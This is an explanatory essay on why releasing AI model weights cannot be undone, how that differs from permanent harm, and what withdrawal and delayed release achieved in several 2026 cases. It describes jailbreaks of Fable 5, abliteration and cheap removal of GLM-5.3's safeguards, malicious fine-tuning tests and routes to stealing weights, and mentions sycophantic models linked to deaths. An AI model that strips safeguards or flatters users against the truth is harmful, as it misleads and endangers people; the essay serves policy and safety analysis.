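# Irreversible release and irreversible harm in decisions to deploy AI models

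## What are the two kinds of irreversibility?

Deploying an AI model means giving people outside the company that built it a way to use it. A deployment can be irreversible in two ways. The developer may be unable to take the model back because other people hold copies of it, and the damage that someone does with the model may be impossible to repair. Either can happen without the other. For example, a developer may be able to shut a model down within minutes, but that would not undo the deaths from an attack that someone had already used the model to plan.

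*Withdrawal* means ending the public's access to a model after its deployment. An *irreversible release* is one after which no one can end that access. A *permanent harm* is one that nobody can repair or make good, whatever happens to the model. "Irreversible" can describe both the release and the harm, but writers on AI policy mostly use it for the release.

### How a model leaves its developer's reach

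A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and its *weights* are the numbers that determine how strongly one unit influences the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that an algorithm sets these numbers during training by adjusting them whenever the model makes mistakes. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further to change its behavior.

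Weights are also data that a computer can copy like any other file. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model has 405 billion of them. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), they need 810 gigabytes of memory at their original precision and 405 gigabytes at a lower precision. An ordinary external hard drive can store either version.

A developer that wants to keep control of a model stores the weights only on its own servers or a provider's. Users of such a *hosted model* send in requests and receive answers. Every request passes through machines that the operator controls, so the operator can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse, block a particular user or shut the model down. It can also replace a flawed version with a corrected one for everyone at once.

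An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that this label overstates what most developers share, since they tend to withhold the training data or the full code, which are needed to rebuild the model from scratch. The distinction hardly matters for withdrawing a model, because anyone who has the weights can keep using and modifying it.

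The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access to a model, ranging from no access for outsiders to full openness. At the second level, people can use the model through a single application. At the third, other people's software can use it through a programming interface (an API), and at the fourth, the API also lets customers adapt the model with further training. The last three levels all involve downloadable weights and differ in how much data and code come with them, and on what terms. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, identifies the point at which the weights become public as a critical boundary on this scale. Before that point, the developer can update filters, revoke access or turn the system off, but afterwards it can do none of this to the copies that others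 hold.

Some models are available both as downloadable weights and as a hosted service. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, for example, and several companies also host it. If those companies stopped, their customers would lose the service, but everyone who had downloaded the weights would still have the model. Whether a release is reversible therefore depends on whether the weights are public, regardless of how most people use the model.

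A developer can also move along the range in steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes a staged release of the model GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. The developer then widened access and offered an API, and it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. It could have stopped or turned back at every stage except the last. The framework also mentions downloads restricted to approved users, which are harder to place on the range. The developer chooses who gets the file, but after that, little besides a contract and the user's good faith keeps it from spreading.

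A developer cannot simply delete a model once it has published the weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained why in a 2024 report on models with widely available weights. A distribution site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other routes. NTIA's example was Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another. Because there is no central server, the developer has nobody to ask to delete the file.

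A developer may forbid certain uses in a model's licence, but Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce. They point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

Hardware limits what people can do with a copy. The chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B locally cost at least $200,000 at the early-2025 prices that Solaiman and colleagues used, though users can rent computing power instead. Small models run on a personal computer. Large models therefore often depend on commercial data centres, which is why NTIA considered model size relevant to how well takedown requests work. The companies that own the data centres have some influence, but the developer still has no access to copies on other people's machines.

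The irreversibility of release can also benefit users. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that open-weight models help national independence because the producer cannot revoke access and sensitive data can stay local. A hospital or ministry that holds the weights can keep using the same version for as long as it has working hardware, whereas a company that hosts a model may change or end the service.

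Even if a developer never publishes a model's weights, it can fully withdraw the model only as long as nobody steals them. If thieves copied the weights of a hosted model, the developer could close its own service but could not withdraw the stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but judged that current security might not hold against the most capable attackers.

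### Four combinations

Whether a developer can withdraw a model and whether anyone can repair the harm are separate questions, so there are four cases. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Repairable harm | Permanent harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | A faulty update makes a model miscalculate customers' bills. The developer restores the previous version the same day, and the shops correct the bills. | An attacker plans a bombing with the model's help, and people die. The developer then ends all access to the model. |
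| **Open-weight model** | Fraudsters use a downloaded model to write convincing messages in a bank's name. The bank refunds the victims, while the model stays in circulation. | A group uses a downloaded model to help it make a pathogen, and the release of the pathogen starts a pandemic. |

The bombing shows that a reversible deployment can lead to a permanent harm. Ending access affects what people can do with the model from then on, but it does not undo the attack or retrieve the plan the attacker already has. The bombing is invented, but the United Nations panel reports that sycophantic AI behaviour, in which a model confirms what users already believe whether or not it is true, has been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. Its summary does not name the models, so these cases cannot be assigned to a row of the table, and "linked to" is weaker than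 "caused by". If the link is causal, the deaths belong in the right-hand column, because no later change to the models could reverse them.

The bank fraud is the reverse case. The release is irreversible, but the victims get their money back without anyone having to withdraw the model. The refund doesn't change the chance that the same people, or others with the model file, will commit another fraud next week.

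One reason the two questions come apart is that different people answer them. Withdrawal is in the hands of the developer and whoever hosts the model. Repair depends on banks, hospitals, engineers and insurers, and on what they prepared in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives offline backups as an example of a measure for recovering from cyberattacks. With good backups a company can rebuild its systems after an attack. Without them, the same attack, planned with the same model, may destroy records that nobody can reconstruct. The form of deployment is identical in both cases. (Where exactly the line between repairable and permanent falls is a question of its own.)

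An irreversible release need not lead to serious harm. In July 2025, when Özcan and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. The developers cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded, and many of these models are small. Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models at the time, though they warned against treating its absence as evidence of safety. The warning is fair, because the models were becoming more capable. But the record shows that the fact that a release is irreversible is a poor guide to how much damage it will do.

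### What official statements call irreversible

Statements about open-weight models use strong language, and nearly all of it concerns the model. NTIA wrote that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access to the weights". NTIA was writing under an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, so its document is no longer current policy, but the technical point still holds. Elsewhere, NTIA more cautiously called it difficult to "un-release" weights, and for that reason thought any restriction would work best on models not yet widely released.

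The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." It explains that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", although removing a model from hosting platforms makes it significantly harder for casual users with bad intentions to obtain it. This distinction reconciles NTIA's "cannot", which fits removing every copy, with its "difficult", which fits making copies harder to find.

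Neither document asserts that the harms of open-weight models are irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the impossibility of recall makes it harder to mitigate the harms that may result from a dangerous model. That would make little sense if "irreversible" already covered the harm, since a harm that people can still mitigate is not yet final and total. Zhang explicitly limits the word's scope. After describing how users can copy, modify and redistribute a model outside the developer's view, he concludes, "In this sense, open-weight releases are irreversible".

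Tse and colleagues also mostly distinguish irreversible release from irreversible harm. They call open releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, and they apply the phrase "difficult or impossible to reverse" to the release. But their summary also refers to "distinct, irreversible risks", which a reader could easily take to mean permanent damage. The examples that follow describe what happens to the model: users can remove its safeguards, use it for malicious purposes and distribute it beyond the reach of anyone accountable. Under their framework, developers should turn to responses across the wider ecosystem if a model proves unacceptably dangerous after its weights are out, which assumes that something useful can still be done.

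An irreversible release can make some harms slower to repair, or make the repair less complete. Tse and colleagues note that a developer who cannot observe how people use a model also cannot trace a misuse to its source, which makes harmful applications harder to prevent and remedy. This point concerns only the difficulty of repair, so all four combinations of reversible or irreversible release and harm remain possible.

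People still misuse hosted models, even though these come with more controls than open-weight models. In a table comparing forms of release, the United Nations panel rates the developer's ability to mitigate misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary ones.

### The puzzle

According to the official statements, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to withdraw the model. In the left-hand column of the table, the developer uses that power when it notices the faulty update and restores the old version. The shops then correct the bills.

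The right-hand column is less clear. Suppose a developer fears that its model could contribute to a pandemic. The developer could cut off all access to a hosted model on the day the outbreak became known, but could not do this with an open-weight model. Cutting off access would not bring back the people who had died, though, and the pathogen would keep spreading without further help from the model. It seems to follow that the power to withdraw a model is least useful against the harms people fear most, and that for those harms open release and hosted deployment are equivalent.

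Someone who accepts this reasoning could conclude either that opening the weights of a dangerous model is no worse than hosting it, or that hosting it is just as unacceptable as opening the weights, so the reasoning does not in itself favour open release. Both conclusions assume that withdrawing a model matters only if it can repair harm that has already happened. On that assumption, being able to withdraw the model adds nothing when the harm is permanent.

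## What can be undone after a model is released?

A developer that regrets releasing a model may want to end people's access to it, eliminate the copies, take back the knowledge and outputs that users have already gained from it, and undo the harm already done with it. Withdrawing a hosted model ends access, and leaves no copies in other hands if the weights never left the servers of the developer and its hosting partners. It does not take back the knowledge and outputs or undo the harm.

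Suppose a user asks a hosted model to examine a shop's payment software, and the model finds a flaw and writes an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to break in. If the developer then withdraws the model, the user cannot ask it for a second exploit or for help when the first one fails. But he still has the code and understands the flaw, and he can share both. If he has already stolen customers' card numbers, the shop and the banks still have to deal with the theft. The model's outputs can also preserve part of its ability, because another developer can train a new model on a large collection of its answers.

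The table compares this case with that of a developer who deletes an open-weight model from its download page.

| | Withdrawing a hosted model | Deleting an open-weight model's download page |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Ends for everyone | Ends only for people who have no copy and find no other source |
| **Copies** | None remain outside, unless someone stole the weights | All downloaded copies remain |
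| **Knowledge and outputs** | Remain with users | Remain with users, who can also produce more |
| **Harm already done** | Remains | Remains |

Withdrawing a model is the bluntest of the controls a developer has while hosting it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) believes that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses the other controls too.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

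In June 2026 a government forced the American company Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, at very short notice. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

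At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order forbidding it to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to the two models without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg News story based on a copy of the letter and republished by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, it objected to the recall of a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

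Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, which is relevant to whether the order was necessary but not to what it achieved.

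The order ended access within hours, but it could not remove anything that users had produced between 9 and 12 June. The Amazon researchers still had their prompts, their list of vulnerabilities and their demonstration code, and an attacker who had obtained an exploit in those three days would have kept it too. Anthropic kept customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Because the model had been public for only three days, these records should have covered all of its use. The company might have been able to use them to find out who had received an exploit and warn the owner of the software, but it could not have retrieved the exploit. Anthropic said that nobody had told it of a jailbreak with a harmful result.

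On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the controls in place for everyone else. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the technology would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

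Anthropic used the interval to train a new classifier. It reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. Every user who returned on 1 July got the version with the new classifier, and nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of the old one.

The withdrawal was itself reversible. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. If that was right, its customers lost 19 days of service because of a mistake, which is a real but limited harm.

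The legal basis for such an order is less secure than the technical means of carrying it out. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two ways the order departed from past practice. The Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill that would give it the authority to control such use. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the order annulled. A government that wants a hosted model withdrawn may therefore lack the legal power to demand it, which would leave the decision with the developer.

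### GLM-5.2, published in the same week

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, was releasing its model GLM-5.2 at the time. LatestLY reports that subscribers to the company's coding service got access on 13 June and that the public release followed on 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter. Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

The US government was an early user of GLM-5.2. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the center ran them on its own cloud servers and did not use Z.ai's service. The Commerce Department, which had just cut off access to Anthropic's models, therefore had a working copy of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai could not switch off.

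Commerce could not have recalled GLM-5.2 with a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic. Z.ai is a Chinese company, so an American order would have been hard to enforce. Even if the Chinese authorities had given the order and Z.ai had obeyed at once, the company could only have shut down its own service and removed its own download page. CAISI's copy and everyone else's would have kept running.

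The models in this comparison were not equally capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and well below those of the strongest American models. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model that could no longer be controlled was more dangerous than the one that was shut down.

The difference was the chance to correct a mistake. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused on ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step. Z.ai could publish a better version, but it could not make anyone install it. CAISI also pointed out that its tests measured only how easily users could misuse the model through prompts. People who run the weights themselves can go further, for instance through *abliteration*, which edits the weights so that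 the model stops refusing.

Z.ai publicly presented GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found no results from the company on cyber capabilities or safeguards. Two months later, with the next version, Z.ai publicly addressed these risks and postponed releasing the weights.

### Postponing the release of the weights

A developer that intends to publish a model can still choose when. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that wrote passable English prose, but held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It first published three smaller versions, in order of increasing size, and watched what people did with them. It released the full model's weights in November, and wrote then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

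The gaps in 2026 were much shorter. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, 11 days after it began offering the model as a hosted service. During those days it could observe how customers used the model, and could still have cancelled the release of the weights. A developer may also like such a gap for commercial reasons, because it is the only seller until the weights are published. Outsiders also worked quickly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly by British and American government testers, appeared on 23 July.

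Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. The company had further trained GLM-5.2's base model to make it. *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model card that accompanies the download, says that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". According to a news report that TraeAI reposted, the announcement justified the staged release with "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same skill serves defenders and attackers.

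Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Wagner has a connection to Z.ai, since his organisation wrote a risk framework with the lab. The delay may have been shorter than planned, because noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the publication of the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule.

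### What the delay of GLM-5.3 achieved

The delay gave the security partners time to test the model and software maintainers time to repair flaws. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a website listing the vulnerabilities that its GLM models had found. The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026) counted 2,436 of them around the launch. Z.ai had disclosed 53 and was keeping the details of the other 2,383 under embargo. The models had found these flaws before the delay began, so only repairs made during the delay can be credited to it, and no public count of those repairs exists. After the weights came out, anyone with enough hardware could use the model to search the same software for flaws.

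Z.ai also used the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. It is hard to judge from the company's own documents whether this helped. The model card contains detailed results for coding and for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but none from safety evaluations, so readers cannot tell what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed anything because of it.

Outsiders tested GLM-5.3's safeguards a month after its release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report that Anthropic published on 29 September, found that simple techniques for getting around the safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A few days later, the blogger Jeroen Vonk discussed the report in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) and put the cost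 of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

The safeguards were the part of the preparation least likely to last. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

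Fasano and colleagues also compared GLM-5.3's capabilities with those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself. One benchmark, ExploitBench, starts from known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show which model is better. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of cases, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none.

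In another experiment, a researcher at Anthropic had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser. The researcher spent less than an hour on it. Vonk recounts that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, which is a reason to check its findings against other measurements. Two others are broadly consistent with them. CAISI had published an assessment on 17 September that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular later tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers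 say* (2026).

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This counts against the idea that publishing the weights would lead to disaster within weeks. It is weaker evidence about smaller or hidden attacks, because attackers seldom reveal which model they used and Z.ai keeps no records of what happens on other people's machines.

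The order of events matters more for the question of what can be undone. If noze's date is right, CAISI's assessment appeared 23 days after the weights and Anthropic's report 35 days after. Both came too late for Z.ai to do anything about the downloaded copies. The delay was useful only for discoveries that someone made within it, and at less than two weeks it was too short for these. Earlier access for the same testers might have brought their findings forward. (How long a developer should wait, given what waiting costs, is a separate question.)

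### Testing the model that others could make of it

Ordinary safety tests examine a model as its developer built it. That is not enough for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The two models have about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. In July, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, postponed their release to allow more safety testing.

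Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the central test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as a well-equipped attacker and tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it practically stopped refusing. To improve its biology skills, they trained it on tasks relevant to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges that require breaking into a practice system.

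OpenAI then compared the retrained gpt-oss with other models. It performed worse than o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, "High" means roughly that a model could give a person with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The retrained gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the method. The experts made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that they had marked as most urgent. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights on 5 August 2025.

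This kind of test suits an irreversible decision better than a test of refusals does, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. Its weakness is that it covers only one team's methods at one time. Copies of gpt-oss will still exist when people know better ways to train them, and OpenAI cannot make the decision again with that knowledge. This would have been a strong reason for caution if the retrained model had come close to the threshold. A wide margin makes it less worrying, though nobody knows how wide the margin must be to allow for future improvements in training.

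### What still limits published weights

Even when a published model cannot be recalled, some things slow its spread, most obviously its size. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each have 753 billion weights, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte per weight. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in this form on cloud servers with several types of Nvidia data-centre chips. One of them, the H200, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need six of these chips, and the model needs more memory while it runs. Few individuals own such equipment.

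But users can rent the chips, as CAISI did, or *quantize* the model, which shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte per weight, GLM-5.3 would need about 377 gigabytes. Its page on Hugging Face linked to 37 quantized versions and showed 410,074 downloads in a month. That figure may include many downloads by the same user or automated system, but it still suggests that Z.ai would achieve little by deleting its page. Hugging Face would also have to find and remove the derived versions.

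Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is not much of an obstacle either. It requires very large companies to get permission for a certain kind of use, but noze judges that it works like the MIT licence for everyone else. The restriction seems to protect Z.ai's business more than guard against misuse.

Governments can put pressure on intermediaries, the companies that supply downloads or computing power. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. If the Commerce Department's June 2026 theory that remote access to a model counts as an export holds up, the department could in principle require an American cloud company to get a licence to host GLM-5.3 for foreign customers. This would make the model less convenient to use and could keep some people without their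 own hardware from using it. It would not affect a copy on a server in a country that doesn't cooperate. US export controls have also generally not covered published information, so the government might need new rules first.

A well-funded group with a copy of the weights and its own chips faces hardly any of these limits.

### When someone steals the weights

A hosted model can become impossible to withdraw without any decision by its developer if someone steals its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 distinct ways of attacking the security of model weights, including breaking into the network, bribing or threatening employees, and getting physical access to the machines. Each additional place that holds the weights also has to be protected. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon,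 Google and Microsoft as well as its own services.

A leak can also start with someone who received the weights legitimately. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download, so Meta could no longer choose who got them.

The size of the file helps defenders somewhat, because a thief has to move it out. Moving 753 gigabytes takes about an hour and 40 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the operator limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the transfer takes almost nine days, which leaves far more time to notice it. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was introducing such limits, though they don't help against someone who carries the weights out on a storage device.

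Theft differs from publication in who ends up with the model. A spy agency might keep the weights to itself, whereas a criminal might sell them or put them online. The developer may not know that a copy exists, and so may keep acting as if it could withdraw the model. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have the model without Anthropic's classifiers, which run as separate systems.

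## When does a harm count as permanent?

Whether anyone can withdraw a model depends on who holds the weights. It is harder to settle whether a harm is permanent, because in one sense every loss is permanent. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that time does not run backwards, so someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. By this standard, a customer who spends ten minutes correcting a chatbot's mistake has suffered an irreversible loss.

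Whether a harm counts as permanent also depends on how narrowly one describes the act. A government can tear up a highway, but it cannot change the fact that the land was used for a highway in May. A useful definition of permanent harm has to exclude losses that consist only of time having passed.

### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable losses

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible environmental damage usually have one of two more specific ideas in mind. One, from economics, is the loss of flexibility while important information is missing. A government that does not know how much damage global warming will do may pay to cut emissions now, so that later governments can still respond if the damage turns out to be high. It is paying for option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

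The other idea, from environmental ethics, concerns the loss of something irreplaceable. If a species of elephant dies out, neither money nor another species makes up for it. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable with money, meaning that people do not value the two on the same scale. He adds that they are not infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect a species, and even parents take some precautions for their children and not others.

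Sunstein thinks lost flexibility best describes the problem of climate change and irreplaceable loss best describes extinction. AI raises both kinds of problem. Publishing a model's weights is a clear loss of flexibility. Z.ai gave up a choice when it published GLM-5.3 before CAISI and Anthropic had reported on it, which would have been a loss even if nobody had ever misused the model. A government would lose flexibility more slowly if it relied on AI systems for so long that it no longer employed anyone who could do the work without them.

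A death, the exposure of someone's medical history and the destruction of the only copy of an archive are better described as irreplaceable losses than as lost options. Better information might have prevented them, but it cannot undo them. A pandemic involves both kinds of loss, because the people who die are irreplaceable and governments have fewer options once a pathogen is spreading.

### Four grades of harm

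Sunstein suggests that harms often fall on a continuum from repairable to irreparable, and that the real issue is how much a repair would cost. The time a repair takes also matters. A felled forest may grow back in two centuries, but that is too late to help the people who lived from it. For decisions about AI models, it seems reasonable to call a harm permanent if nobody can repair it at a bearable cost while the loss still matters.

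Some cases are borderline. If criminals encrypt a hospital's records and there is no backup, the loss looks permanent, but the police may seize the decryption key a year later. The recovered records may then be useful for research, though too late to help some of the patients.

With that caveat, harms fall into four grades.

| Grade | What people can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Restore the earlier state | An AI program overwrites a file, and the owner restores a saved copy |
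| **Compensable** | Give the victim something acceptable in place of what was lost | A bank refunds money that a customer lost to fraud |
| **Permanent but bounded** | Prevent further harm, but not repair this one | A person dies, or a private diagnosis becomes public |
| **Existential** | Nothing that would restore humanity's prospects | Humanity dies out |

Reversible and compensable harms are repairable, while bounded and existential harms are permanent. Bounded harms can be very large. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be a bounded harm if the survivors could rebuild and carry on.

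Leaks may belong in different grades, depending on the secret. A leaked password does no lasting damage if its owner changes it before anyone uses it, but a patient cannot change a leaked diagnosis.

The idea of an existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. This definition includes some outcomes that people would survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

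The main argument for grading such catastrophes separately is that they take away the future as well as the present. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction ends human history. People who give no weight to lives that would never begin will see a smaller difference between the wars, but they can still accept a separate grade, since extinction leaves nobody to rebuild.

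### Compensation is weaker than reversal

A refund and a restored file both count as repair, but they achieve different things. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) makes this difference precise for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using tools such as email or databases. It sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them.

- **R0, no effect:** the action changes nothing outside the agent, as when it reads a file.
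- **R1, restorable:** the earlier state can come back exactly.
- **R2, compensable:** a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited and knowable cost.
- **R3, hard to recover:** recovery needs another person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of effort.
- **R4, irreversible:** nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it.

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, the person or agent acting already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it from the server, because the customer may have read it. Under the suggested policy, an agent may take an R1 action and report it afterwards, but for an R2 action it must ask permission or stay within an approved budget.

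The difference between the two classes can be small. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi created tables in a database and then deleted them. Deleting an ordinary table left no trace in the database's contents, but deleting a table with automatic numbering left behind an empty internal table. The leftover table is probably harmless, and most users would accept it, but the database is not in its earlier state.

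Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action can cause serious harm before any compensation arrives. Suppose a fraudster empties someone's account and the bank refunds the money three weeks later. The refund restores the balance, but the customer may have missed a rent payment and lost a flat in the meantime.

Their definition of R2 lets the acting party decide whether the remaining difference is acceptable, which limits its use for harms from AI models more widely. It works when a company's agent changes the company's own database, but a fraudster or an AI developer should not be the one to decide whether a stranger has received enough to make up for a harm. Even a neutral judge may struggle to decide that. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that some losses are irreparable because nothing anyone can do is enough, and that outsiders may never know whether a remedy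 is enough.

People also seem to call actions reversible too readily. Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue of 536 tools placed 31 in R1. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, including all 31, and rated only two of the 150 as R1. Where the two sets of ratings disagreed, the review nearly always gave the less reversible class. This is weak evidence about the tools, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and made most of the ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. But it suggests that actions labelled "reversible" are often reversible only under conditions that someone should check.

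Restoration can itself cause a loss. In another experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then added something to it, and the experimenters put back the saved copy. In all eight trials, this removed the colleague's work along with the agent's edit. Similarly, a company that restores last week's database after an AI-assisted attack could lose the orders that came in since.

### Permanence and size

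Of the four grades, only the existential one implies anything about how large a harm is. Sunstein's example of a trivial permanent loss is a wisdom tooth. Sending a lunch invitation to the wrong person belongs in R4 because the recipient can't unread it, but the consequences are slight. A single death is permanent and terrible, but it is a much smaller harm than a pandemic.

A financial crash may wipe out trillions of dollars, but share prices can recover, businesses can rehire and governments can repay depositors. Some of its effects will still be permanent, such as the death of a patient whose hospital ran out of money. Grading these effects separately makes more sense than asking whether the crash as a whole was permanent.

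Legal standards do not always require an irreversible harm to be serious as well. The 1992 Rio Declaration calls for precautions against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Read literally, this would cover the loss of a tiny forest with no wildlife, which Sunstein thinks hardly justifies a special principle. American courts apply a stricter test before issuing a preliminary injunction, which stops someone from acting while a case is pending. As Sunstein describes it, the threatened harm must be both serious and irreparable.

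On one reading of irreversibility, which Sunstein accepts, permanence is just one of the things that make a harm large. An illness that never ends is worse than one that lasts a week, and 200 deaths are worse than 200 recoveries. On that reading, someone who has already counted every future year of suffering in an estimate of the harm should not add a further penalty for permanence, because that would count the same years twice.

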